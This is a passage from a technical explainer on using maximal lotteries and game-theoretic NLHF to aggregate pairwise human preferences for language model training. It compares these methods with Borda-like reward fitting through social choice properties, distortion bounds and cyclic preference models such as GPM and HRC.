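The French mathematician Germain Kreweras first considered these lotteries in a 1965 paper. He used only the direction of each majority, so a win counted as +1 whether it was narrow or unanimous. Peter Fishburn, the utility theorist mentioned earlier, arrived at the idea independently and developed it much further. In *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984), he proposed building a lottery from the ballots and drawing the winner from it. His version lets the designer transform the margins first, as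 long as opposite margins stay opposite, so it covers both Kreweras's game and the one described here.

This choice affects the outcome. With groups of 45%, 30% and 25%, Kreweras's version gives A, B and C equally often, because it ignores the sizes of the majorities. A randomly drawn judge would prefer that mixture only 45% of the time when comparing it with a policy that always gives A. Developers who reduce several judgements of each pair to a majority label would be using Kreweras's version, so they would lose the 50% guarantee for individual judges.

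Researchers in several other fields, including economics, mathematics, political science and computer science, then rediscovered the idea, according to Brandl and colleagues. Some of this work concerns tournaments, in which every pair of contestants has exactly one winner. In a tournament game, as in Kreweras's version, a player scores +1 for naming the winner of a pair and −1 for naming the loser. The economists Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton studied this game in 1993 and called the options that get a positive probability in equilibrium the "bipartisan set". The game can also describe two political parties choosing their platforms.

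The idea reached machine learning through the dueling bandits problem, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes its reward. In the dueling version, the learner chooses two actions and observes only which one wins. For example, a search engine can mix results from two rankings on one page and observe which ranking's links a user prefers.

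Most earlier work on the problem assumed a Condorcet winner. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped that assumption and aimed for a randomised choice that wins at least half of its duels against any other choice. They called it a von Neumann winner, which is the same as a maximal lottery. They also allowed the best action to depend on context, such as the search query. Each option in their game is a policy, a rule that chooses an action for every context, and the solution is a mixture of policies.

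This makes the game very large. The first of their three algorithms runs two copies of a standard learning method against each other, and its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies. The other two need time and memory that grow only with the logarithm of that number, provided the learner can use an ordinary classification algorithm to find the best policy for given losses.

Munos and colleagues made the equilibrium a training target for language models. Their payoff is the pairwise preference probability instead of the margin, but since P = (M + 1)/2, this only shifts and rescales the scores, leaving the equilibrium unchanged. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the name "minimax winner" and traced it to Kreweras. They pointed out that one policy can replace a mixture of policies by drawing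 each response with its probability averaged over the mixture. A language model already draws its responses at random, so a single model can serve as the whole lottery. They also proved that an equilibrium always exists in which both players use the same strategy, so developers can train one model against itself.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues later proved that the target of NLHF without a KL penalty is a maximal lottery, even if some people are indifferent between responses. An indifferent person should count as half a vote for each response. If indifferent people choose at random, the comparison data will already split their votes this way on average. If they tend to pick whichever response they see first, developers need to randomise the order.

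### Fishburn's utility for a single person

Fishburn had already used the same mathematics in 1982 to describe the preferences of one person. Standard utility theory gives each option x a number, u(x), which rules out cycles. Fishburn gave a number to each pair of options instead. The number φ(x, y) is positive if the person prefers x to y, and larger if the preference is stronger. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) sets out the two conditions that φ must meet:

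- it is skew-symmetric, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y);
- it is bilinear, so its value for two lotteries is the average over their draws, φ(p, q) = Σ_x Σ_y p(x) q(y) φ(x, y).

This is called skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. Ordinary utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Economists had already represented non-transitive preferences by assigning numbers to pairs of options. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) credits Shafer with doing so in 1974 for consumers choosing between bundles of goods. Bilinearity extends such numbers from pairs of options to pairs of lotteries.

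It also gives the size of φ a testable meaning. Ann, from the money pump, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose that φ(A, B) = 2 and φ(B, C) = 1, and that she can choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The theory predicts that she is indifferent when 2p − (1 − p) = 0, or p = 1/3. A researcher could therefore find the relative strength of her preferences for A over B and B over C by varying p until she is indifferent.

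Ann's numbers form a skew-symmetric matrix, as the margins do, so by the minimax theorem there is a lottery that she likes at least as much as any other. If φ(C, A) = 1, the three-response formula gives A and B with probability 1/4 each and C with probability 1/2. Her pairwise preferences and their strengths therefore determine a choice from all three options, if she is willing to leave it to chance. But this doesn't protect her from the trader. If the draw gives her A, she still prefers C, and she has to stick with the result to avoid paying for another round of trades.

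The margin game treats each judge as a person of this kind, with φ(x, y) = 1 when they prefer x to y and −1 when they prefer y to x. Averaging these values over all judges gives the margin, M(x, y). Brandl and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as maximising social welfare in this sense. The method therefore gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. It also assumes that judges compare lotteries only by how often each produces the better response. This can lead to cycles even for a judge with an ordinary ranking, as in the earlier example of nine numbered responses.

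## What social choice theory says for and against each rule

Two developers can start with the same comparisons and get different policies if one fits scores and the other looks for the maximal lottery. Social choice theorists judge these rules by properties such as whether they always pick the Condorcet winner. No rule has every desirable property, so a developer has to decide which ones matter most.

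### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known result of this kind. He considered rules that turn the judges' rankings into one collective ranking, whatever those rankings are. With three or more options, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if every judge prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each judge ranks x against y.
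- No dictator: no judge's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

The Borda count violates independence. In the earlier colour example, red leads blue by 7 wins to 6. If the two judges who like red best move green from second place to last, blue gains two wins over green and overtakes red by 8 to 7, even though no judge has changed their mind about red and blue.

Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The maximal lottery doesn't produce a ranking either. It compares two lotteries by their average margin, which depends only on how judges compare the options in those lotteries. These comparisons can also form a cycle, since always giving A can beat always giving B, which can beat always giving C, which can beat always giving A. Randomisation helps because some lottery is always unbeaten, so the rule can choose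 it without ranking everything. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt (2020) that, once lotteries are allowed, the maximal lottery is the only rule that meets Arrow's key conditions.

Brandl and colleagues describe a related property. A maximal lottery stays maximal when a response it never picks is removed. The Borda count lacks this property, because removing green changes the winner from red to blue even though green never wins.

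Adding a response can still change the lottery greatly. With only A and B from Condorcet's three groups, the lottery always gives A, which two-thirds of judges prefer. Adding C completes the cycle, and the lottery then gives A and B equally often, although nobody has changed their mind about them. A defender can reply that C is relevant because most judges prefer it to A. Even so, the relative chances of A and B depend on more than opinions about A and B.

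### Majorities and copies

The table compares the two rules. The Borda column describes the ideal fit from earlier, with a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response.

| Property | Borda-like reward fitting | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the Condorcet winner if there is one | No | Yes |
| Picks only from the Smith set | No | Yes |
| Ignores exact copies of a response | No | Yes |
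| Barely reacts to near-copies | No | Not always |
| Keeps a choice that two groups share when they merge | Yes | Yes |
| Never penalises a response for gaining support | Yes | No |

In the colour example, the maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner, blue, while the fit prefers red. Borda can also pick an option outside the Smith set when there is a cycle. Suppose 55% of judges rank A, B and C above D, and D above E. The other 45% rank D first, then E, then A, B and C. Within both groups, the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally common. A, B and C then form a cycle, and 55% of judges prefer each of them to D and to E, so they make up the Smith set. But D has the highest Borda score, 0.59 against 0.53 for each of A, B and C, because everyone prefers it to E. The maximal lottery picks A, B and C a third of the time each.

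Exact copies also affect the two rules differently. In Condorcet's cycle of three equal groups, all three Borda scores are 1/2. Now add a copy of A that judges like exactly as much as the original. C beats both copies two to one, so its score rises to 0.56. B loses to both, so its score falls to 0.44. The fit puts C first because A appears twice. The maximal lottery still selects B and C a third of the time each, and the two copies of A share the remaining third.

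Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original. Suppose B beats A by 50.5% to 49.5%, so the lottery always picks B. A slight rewording of A might beat B by the same margin and also beat the original A. The lottery would then always pick the rewording, and B's probability would fall from 100% to zero.

Such a jump can happen only when a contest was already nearly tied. If the original lottery is unique, a close enough copy hardly changes the probabilities of the other responses. How close the copy must be depends on how narrow the majorities are, so no single threshold works for every prompt. Borda scores have a worse problem, because even a perfect copy changes them by a fixed amount. The jump is also less harmful than it looks, because a policy that kept giving B would still win 49.5% of its comparisons with the reworded A.

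### Merging two groups of judges

If a developer collects rankings from two groups of people and both groups' results favour the same policy, it would be odd for the combined data to favour a different one. Brandl and colleagues call the requirement that this never happens population-consistency. Rules that always choose a Condorcet winner can violate it, as the following example shows.

In a group of seven judges, four rank the responses A-C-B and three rank them C-A-B. In a group of six, two rank them A-B-C, two B-C-A and two C-A-B. The table gives the votes.

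| Contest | Seven judges | Six judges | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7–0 | 4–2 | 11–2 |
| A against C | 4–3 | 2–4 | 6–7 |
| C against B | 7–0 | 2–4 | 9–4 |

A is the Condorcet winner in the first group. The second group has a symmetric cycle, so a rule that treats all responses alike and doesn't use lotteries has to declare a three-way tie, which makes A one of the winners there too. But C is the Condorcet winner among all 13 judges, so a rule that follows majorities has to choose C instead of A. According to Brandl and colleagues, Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that every rule of this kind can reject a response when two groups are combined, even if it was among the winners in each.

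Borda avoids this inconsistency by choosing A, which has 17 wins in the merged group to C's 16, but it passes over C, the Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery chooses C and is still consistent, because its policies for the two original groups differ. It always gives A for the first group, but gives each response a third of the time for the second.

If two groups share a maximal lottery, it is also maximal for the merged group. The merged group's margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that scores at least zero against every rival in both groups also does so in the merged group.

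### The theorem behind the maximal lottery

Brandl and colleagues combine population-consistency with composition-consistency, which concerns variants of a response. Responses are variants of each other if no judge ranks any other response between them. Composition-consistency requires that adding variants of one response not change the probabilities of the other responses, and that the rule divide the variants' total probability as it would if they were the only responses available.

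For example, suppose Condorcet's cycle contains two variants of A, and 60% of judges prefer the first to the second. The two variants together must get a third of the probability. If they were the only options, the maximal lottery would always choose the first, so the first gets the whole third and the second gets nothing.

Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four possible options, the maximal lottery is the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both conditions. The theorem covers rules that treat all judges alike, respond continuously to changes in the population, and choose a single lottery in almost every case. With one judge and two options, the rule must also choose the one the judge prefers. Without lotteries, no rule of this kind satisfies both conditions.

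Borda satisfies population-consistency, which preserves agreement between two groups when they are combined, but not composition-consistency, which concerns how a rule handles variants of the same option. If each margin in the game is replaced with its cube, the new equilibrium handles variants correctly but can break an agreement between two groups. The maximal lottery has Borda's consistency across groups and always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, so Brandl and colleagues see their theorem as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

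How much this matters for language models depends mostly on the condition about variants. The condition seems natural, since the number of ways a model phrases an answer is not evidence of what people want. But it applies only when no judge ranks anything else between the variants, and with real paraphrases some judge often will. The theorem then gives no guarantee, although the lottery often handles paraphrases well anyway.

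Judges may also misreport their preferences. In the colour example, the three who like blue best could claim to prefer green to red. Red's total would fall from 7 wins to 4, and blue would win the Borda count with 6. Under the maximal lottery, they have no reason to lie, because they already get blue. Brandl and colleagues report that nobody can manipulate the maximal lottery when there is a strict Condorcet winner. Resistance to manipulation matters more when the public votes on a model's behaviour than when paid labellers have no stake in the result.

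### Gaining support and losing probability

The most awkward property of the maximal lottery is that a response can become less likely because more people prefer it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 60% to 40%. All three margins are 0.2, so the lottery picks each response a third of the time. Now suppose 10% of judges, who had ranked A immediately below B, swap the two. A's margin over B doubles to 0.4, and nothing else changes. By the earlier formula, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the probabilities change as follows.

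| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery before | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lottery after | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Borda score before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Borda score after | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A has gained support but lost probability, while C has gained probability although nobody's opinion of it has changed. If the lottery stayed at a third each, a rival could now win 53% of the time by always giving A. Preventing this requires giving C more probability, because C is the only response that beats A.

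The Borda scores change as most people would expect, with A up, B down and C unchanged. A judge who switched from B-A-C to A-B-C could also reasonably object to the lottery, because it now gives C, their least favourite response, half the time. Kreweras's version of the game, in which the size of each majority doesn't matter, would leave the probabilities at a third each, but it doesn't provide the 50% guarantee.

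This failure is less serious if one sees the lottery as a defence against rival policies rather than a reward for popular responses. It can't hurt a Condorcet winner, which stays at 100% probability as its support grows. But a developer who expects better ratings to make a response more common would find the result very hard to explain, and so would the people who gave the ratings.

Some people will object to any use of chance. Brandl and colleagues accept that lotteries would be highly controversial in an important election, but think them more acceptable for decisions that a group makes repeatedly, such as where colleagues have lunch. A language model may answer similar questions millions of times, so its developer has reason to care about average results. Those averages matter less to a user who asks once and gets a response that most people would like less than another.

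### Breadth and strength of support

Supporters of Borda can argue that pairwise majorities leave out useful evidence. A judge who ranks green between red and blue may see a bigger difference between red and blue than a judge who ranks them next to each other. Borda gives the first judge's preference between red and blue more weight. Arrow's independence condition forbids this, so some people see the condition as too strict.

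The colour example shows when the argument works. Suppose each judge gets a benefit of 1 from their first choice, s from their second and 0 from their last. Red gives the five judges a total benefit of 2 + 3s, because two rank it first and three rank it second. Blue gives a total of 3. Red is therefore better if s is above 1/3, meaning that the judges are reasonably happy with their second choice. If they care mainly about their favourite, blue is better.

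However, rankings can't reveal s. Adding many poor responses that someone ranks between red and blue would also make that person's preference between the two count for more, even if it were no stronger. Broad acceptance is a good reason to choose a response, but Borda scores measure it only relative to the other responses in the pool.

Neither rule directly measures how strongly people prefer a response. If 51% of people slightly prefer one response, 49% strongly prefer the other, and everyone answers consistently, the first wins under both rules. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Their average values are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. A single comparison from each person can't justify that choice, because the votes split evenly,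 as they would if nobody cared which response they got.

### Distortion

Distortion measures how much people can lose when a rule chooses badly, which the properties discussed so far don't. It is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means the rule may deliver only a third of the best achievable average.

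Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person i has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, written uᵢ(y). Each person compares responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

Pᵢ(y ≻ y′) = σ(β · (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′))).

The number β, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The noise in their choices therefore gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely prefers y picks it slightly more than half the time, while someone who strongly prefers y picks it nearly every time.

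Even with unlimited comparisons, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses. NLHF achieves exactly this bound. Gölz and colleagues also write it as (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as β grows, so the bound is about half of β when β is large. For RLHF without a KL penalty, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of NLHF's. Its exact distortion is unknown, but it is always worse than NLHF's when there are at least three responses, and for large β it is at least about β.

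| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF | RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | at most 1.17 |
| 4.595 | 99% | 2.34 | at most 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | at most 25.00 |

The guarantee is better when judges are noisier, meaning β is small. The logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, so average win rates then closely track differences in average utility. When β is large, moderate and enormous preferences both fall on the flat part of the curve, so a person with an enormous preference has hardly more influence than someone with a moderate one.

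The proof for NLHF is short. Write U(y) for the average utility of y. Gölz and colleagues bound the curve with straight lines and show that

P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ≤ β · (U(y)/4 − ℓ · U(y′)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Averaging over responses gives the same inequality for policies. The equilibrium policy, π, wins at least half its comparisons against π*, the policy with the highest average utility, so the left-hand side is at least zero and U(π)/4 ≥ ℓ · U(π*). Rearranging gives U(π*)/U(π) ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which is the bound above.

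An example shows why no method can do better. Suppose β = 4.595 and 2.3% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from any other. Everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.01 from every other response. The small group's strong preference for A balances the large group's weak preference against it, so every comparison comes out at 50%. A has 2.3 times the average utility of any other response, but the data can't distinguish it from the rest. If people make several comparisons each, a method that looks for patterns in their answers might find A. Even then, the bound applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses every majority contest. Borda and the maximal lottery are both such methods.

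### Distortion with a limit on the policy

RLHF does much worse when the policy has to stay close to the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The table uses their three-response construction with β = 4.595.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
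| Average | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

C is easily the best response, but suppose the reference policy almost never gives it and the KL limit prevents the new policy from giving it much more often. The developer can then choose only between A and B. People prefer A to B 70% of the time, and A's average utility is five times B's.

Now suppose C makes up 99% of the comparison pool. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how they do against C. B wins 4.9% of those comparisons, thanks to its few strong supporters, and A wins 4.6%, so the fit scores B above A and RLHF moves nearly all the probability to B. NLHF uses the direct comparison between A and B and moves the probability to A. With β = 10, the same construction can make A 500 times better than B.

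NLHF's bound of (1/2 + o(1))β still holds here, because it applies to any reference policy, any KL limit and any way of choosing which responses to compare, as long as every pair sometimes appears. The benchmark is the best policy allowed by the same KL limit, so failing to give C does not count against NLHF.

RLHF's exponential distortion depends on a large mismatch between the pool and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match, as they roughly would if developers compared the reference model's own responses. The mismatch could occur when developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses, though a pool that is 99% one response is an extreme case. If developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit for a given β. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about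 Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' comparisons of models and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

This argument for the game does not require cycles. In the example above, C beats both other responses and A beats B, so there is no cycle. Gölz and colleagues also assume that every person has a utility function, so the argument does not rely on anyone having intransitive preferences. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences are always mistakes can still accept it.

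The argument assumes that people's utilities fit on a common scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone is equally reliable. It also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish that NLHF gives higher average utility on ordinary prompts. The guarantee weakens as judges become more consistent, so NLHF's advantage depends partly on judges making the right kind of errors. In the older theory of distortion, which assumes judges never choose the response they value less, Borda and every deterministic rule that picks Condorcet winners have unlimited distortion.

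### Changing the payoff

The game's payoff can be any function Ψ of the pairwise preference probability, written Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)). *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines which choices of Ψ preserve the equilibrium's good properties, assuming that no two responses are exactly tied.

The first player's equilibrium policy always gives the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if

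- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

So the payoff only has to be on the correct side of Ψ(1/2), and it need not increase with the size of the majority. Smith consistency, which requires the policy to give only responses from the Smith set, needs one more condition. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, it must also satisfy

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

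This makes the game symmetric, so neither player has an advantage. The raw probability, Ψ(t) = t, and the log odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), both meet the condition. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log odds equal the difference between two rewards. Shi and colleagues describe the game with the log-odds payoff as a natural generalisation of RLHF.

Squaring the probability, Ψ(t) = t², breaks the symmetry. Suppose six responses form two cycles of three, with majorities of two to one within each cycle, and every response in the first cycle beats every response in the second by 51% to 49%. The Smith set is the first cycle, but with the squared payoff, the first player's equilibrium policy gives responses from the second cycle 23% of the time.

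These results also apply when developers have to estimate preferences, because an imperfect preference model can be treated as a distorted payoff. If the model gets the direction of every majority right and returns 1/2 when comparing a response with itself, the equilibrium still picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. But Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1, and methods that use them can lose Smith consistency.

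Smith consistency therefore gives no reason to prefer the raw probability to many other payoffs, but the theorem by Brandl and colleagues does. For example, cubing the margins meets the conditions set by Shi and colleagues but violates population-consistency. The distortion bound also relies on the raw probability, because its proof requires the equilibrium policy to win at least half of its actual comparisons.

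Shi and colleagues also ask whether a game can produce a policy that reflects how opinion is divided. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and 60% of people prefer one of two responses, one might want the policy to give that response 60% of the time. More generally, each response y would get a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is its Bradley–Terry score. NLHF without a KL penalty doesn't do this, because it always gives the highest-scoring response.

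Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the pairwise preferences gives a game whose only equilibrium policy matches the target for every possible target. Their theorem covers payoffs that depend only on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities, with one constant payoff when both players choose the same response. Under Bradley–Terry, the pairwise preference between two responses determines this ratio.

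A payoff can match the target if it also depends on the total number of responses, n. In one example, the first player earns n − 1 when both players name the same response. When they name different ones, the first player loses the target probability of the second player's response divided by the target probability of the first player's response. With two responses and a target of 60% and 40%, a first player who plays the target earns zero on average, whichever response the second player names. But language models have far too many possible responses for this payoff to be practical. Developers who want probabilities that follow the division of opinion need a proportional rule instead of a different payoff.

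## Models that can represent a cycle

To compute a maximal lottery, developers need the preference probability for every pair of responses, which they must estimate from a limited number of comparisons. Some train a network that takes both responses as input. Others turn each response into a short list of numbers and compare the lists. Both kinds of model can represent a cycle. They predict preferences slightly better than Bradley–Terry on standard benchmarks, but there is little sign that cycles are the reason.

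### Reading two responses together

A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns an estimate of P(y ≻ y′). Munos and colleagues start from a language model, which can already answer questions such as which of two summaries is better, and train it further on human comparisons. As with a reward model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's actual choice, but this probability need not come from a difference between two scores.

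Suppose a share p of judges prefer y to y′ and the model predicts q. The average loss for this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. If developers collect ten times as many comparisons of this pair, its loss counts ten times as much, but the best q is still p. In the earlier colour example, an ideal preference model would therefore return the judges' actual shares for all three pairs, however rare green is in the data.

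Munos and colleagues expect this to help when developers train in several rounds. Developers could keep the old preference model and add new data to it, whereas they would have to refit a reward model when the pool of responses changes.

They acknowledge that the advantage is weaker with finite data, because the estimates are less accurate for pairs with fewer comparisons. For a pair that splits judges 60–40, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and 15 points with ten. Most pairs in a real dataset have one comparison or none, so the network has to generalise from similar text, and common kinds of pairs can override rare ones, as they can in reward models. If nobody compared A with C, Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds of A over B by the odds of B over C. A preference model doesn't have to do this, but it may still guess wrong.

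### The order of the responses

Networks that read both responses can have the same position bias as language models used as judges. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, attribute this to language models reading the second response with the first in view, but not the other way round. Shuffling the order of the responses in the training data reduces the bias, but they report that the outputs remain highly asymmetric.

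Developers can remove the asymmetry by averaging over both orders, as Xu and colleagues did with their judges. If the model gives A a 70% chance when A comes first and a 50% chance when B comes first, the estimate is 60% for A and 40% for B. These estimates add up to 100%. Shi and colleagues found that some preference models in use don't guarantee this. Averaging takes twice as much computation, though, and the average can still be wrong.

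### Responses as vectors

The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, builds the symmetry into its formula. A network reads each response separately, along with the prompt, and returns a vector. In two dimensions, if the vectors of y and y′ are (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), then

s(y ≻ y′) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, and P(y ≻ y′) = σ(s(y ≻ y′)).

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to skew-symmetric bilinear utility, a theory Fishburn used to describe a person with cyclic preferences. The newer models add a network that learns the numbers from text.

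When both vectors have length 1, s is the sine of the counterclockwise angle from y to y′. Each response therefore beats those less than 180 degrees ahead of it. Suppose we place three responses 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.866) and C at (−0.5, −0.866). The comparisons are

- s(A ≻ B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866,
- s(B ≻ C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866,
- s(C ≻ A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866.

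A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability σ(0.866), or 70%. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 would give the two-thirds majorities of Condorcet's example. Without scaling, vectors of length 1 can't produce a probability above 73%. Zhang and colleagues let the network choose scaling factors for each prompt and also divide every score by 0.1 in training.

The same formula can represent a ranking, because responses that all lie within one half-circle can't form a cycle. If the vectors may differ in length and each has the form (r, 1), then s = r − r′, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

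With more dimensions, the model splits the coordinates into pairs, applies the formula to each pair and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with enough dimensions can reproduce any preference matrix, but their proof may use as many dimensions as there are responses. Their trained models had two to eight dimensions, so they only approximated the preferences.

The main attraction of the General Preference Model is that it takes less computation than a network that reads pairs. For 100 responses, a network that reads pairs has to run once for each of the 4,950 pairs, or twice to cover both orders. The General Preference Model runs only 100 times, once per response, like a reward model, and the rest is simple arithmetic. With five responses per prompt, which is more typical in training, the saving is smaller, from 10 or 20 runs to five. The drawback is that the model reads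 each response separately, so it can't check exactly where two responses differ, as a network that sees both at once can.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the General Preference Model could learn cycles. They took responses with AI-generated ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and used a different quality to decide each step of a cycle. The model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. The Bradley–Terry models could not have done much better, because no set of scores can match more than two of the three steps in a cycle. But the test comparisons came from the training dataset, so this is weak evidence that the General Preference Model can predict cycles on new prompts.

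### Splitting preferences into scores and a remainder

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits any matrix of pairwise preferences into a set of score differences plus a remainder, a method taken from earlier work on zero-sum games by Balduzzi and colleagues. Suppose judges prefer response A to B 77% of the time, B to C 71% of the time, and C to A 57% of the time. The table gives the log odds that judges prefer the row response to the column response.

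| | A | B | C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | −1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.2 |

The row averages serve as scores. Their differences form the transitive part, and whatever they leave unexplained is the cyclic part.

| Contest | Log odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B against C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
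| C against A | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

The scores alone would rank the responses A, B, C and predict that A beats C 62% of the time, but A actually wins only 43% of the time. The cyclic part corrects this. With three responses, it has the same value at every step of the cycle. In general, it averages to zero for each response across its comparisons with the others, so it favours no response overall.

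The "cyclic part" needn't come from a cycle, so its name is slightly misleading. Suppose the log odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C. The majorities rank A, B, C, but the cyclic part is 1 in each step from A to B, B to C and C back to A. Given the first two log odds, Bradley–Terry would require 4 for A over C, and the cyclic part accounts for the difference. A model can therefore benefit from having a cyclic part even if nobody's preferences form a cycle.

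The split also depends on the pool of responses, as Borda scores do. If we add a copy of A to the first example, B's average falls to −0.375 and C's rises to −0.075. The transitive part now ranks C above B, even though 71% of judges still prefer B to C. The sum of the two parts doesn't change, so this matters only when a developer uses one part without the other or weights them differently.

### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

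Huang and colleagues object that the General Preference Model can have too few dimensions to represent some preferences. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three. In two dimensions, D can beat only the responses in the half-circle ahead of it, but responses within a half-circle can't form a cycle, so no position for D lets it beat all three. Four dimensions are enough here, because one plane can represent the cycle and another can represent D's advantage.

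They also claim that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles leave no room for a response like D. Their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, but other vectors could represent the same cycle and leave room. The claim still seems right if the model must match the preferences exactly. For example, five-move rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats two others by the same amount, takes up four dimensions by itself.

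Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

s(y ≻ y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′),

where c is the General Preference Model's formula. Since c can't exceed a fixed size, a response with a high enough r beats everything else. A General Preference Model with two more dimensions could represent the same preferences if its vectors could vary in length, so HRC's potential advantage is that dominant responses are easier to learn.

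To test this, Huang and colleagues built sets of four responses in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned which response was dominant. We would expect 75% from a model that gets the three pairs containing the dominant response right and guesses on the other three. Accuracy then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. HRC learned the dominant response faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. A two-dimensional General Preference Model never learned the cycle.

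They also designed a training method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). It modifies SPPO, a self-play method for approaching the game's equilibrium, by changing the preferences from round to round. In round t, it multiplies the transitive part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t, normally with λ = 1, so that the policy learns general quality before finer distinctions. But they trained for only three rounds, so the policy learned mostly from the transitive part, which had weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58, compared with 0, 0.29 and 0.42 for the cyclic part.

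The table gives the results after three rounds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using preference models built on the much smaller Gemma-2B. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model picks the policy's answers over those of GPT-4-Turbo, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard v0.1 has harder prompts and compares the policy's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4.

| Preference model and training method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
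|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.13% | 29.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.08% | 40.9% |
| General Preference Model, SPPO | 40.25% | 42.1% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00% | 43.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75% | 46.8% |

HRC with DSPPO beat Bradley–Terry by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.9 on Arena-Hard. When Huang and colleagues built the preference models on Llama-3.1-8B instead of Gemma-2B, the gains fell to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval (41.90% against 40.56%) and 1.0 point on Arena-Hard (44.7% against 43.7%). When they used the Gemma-2B preference models to train a stronger policy, Gemma-2-9B, the AlpacaEval gain was 3.4 points.

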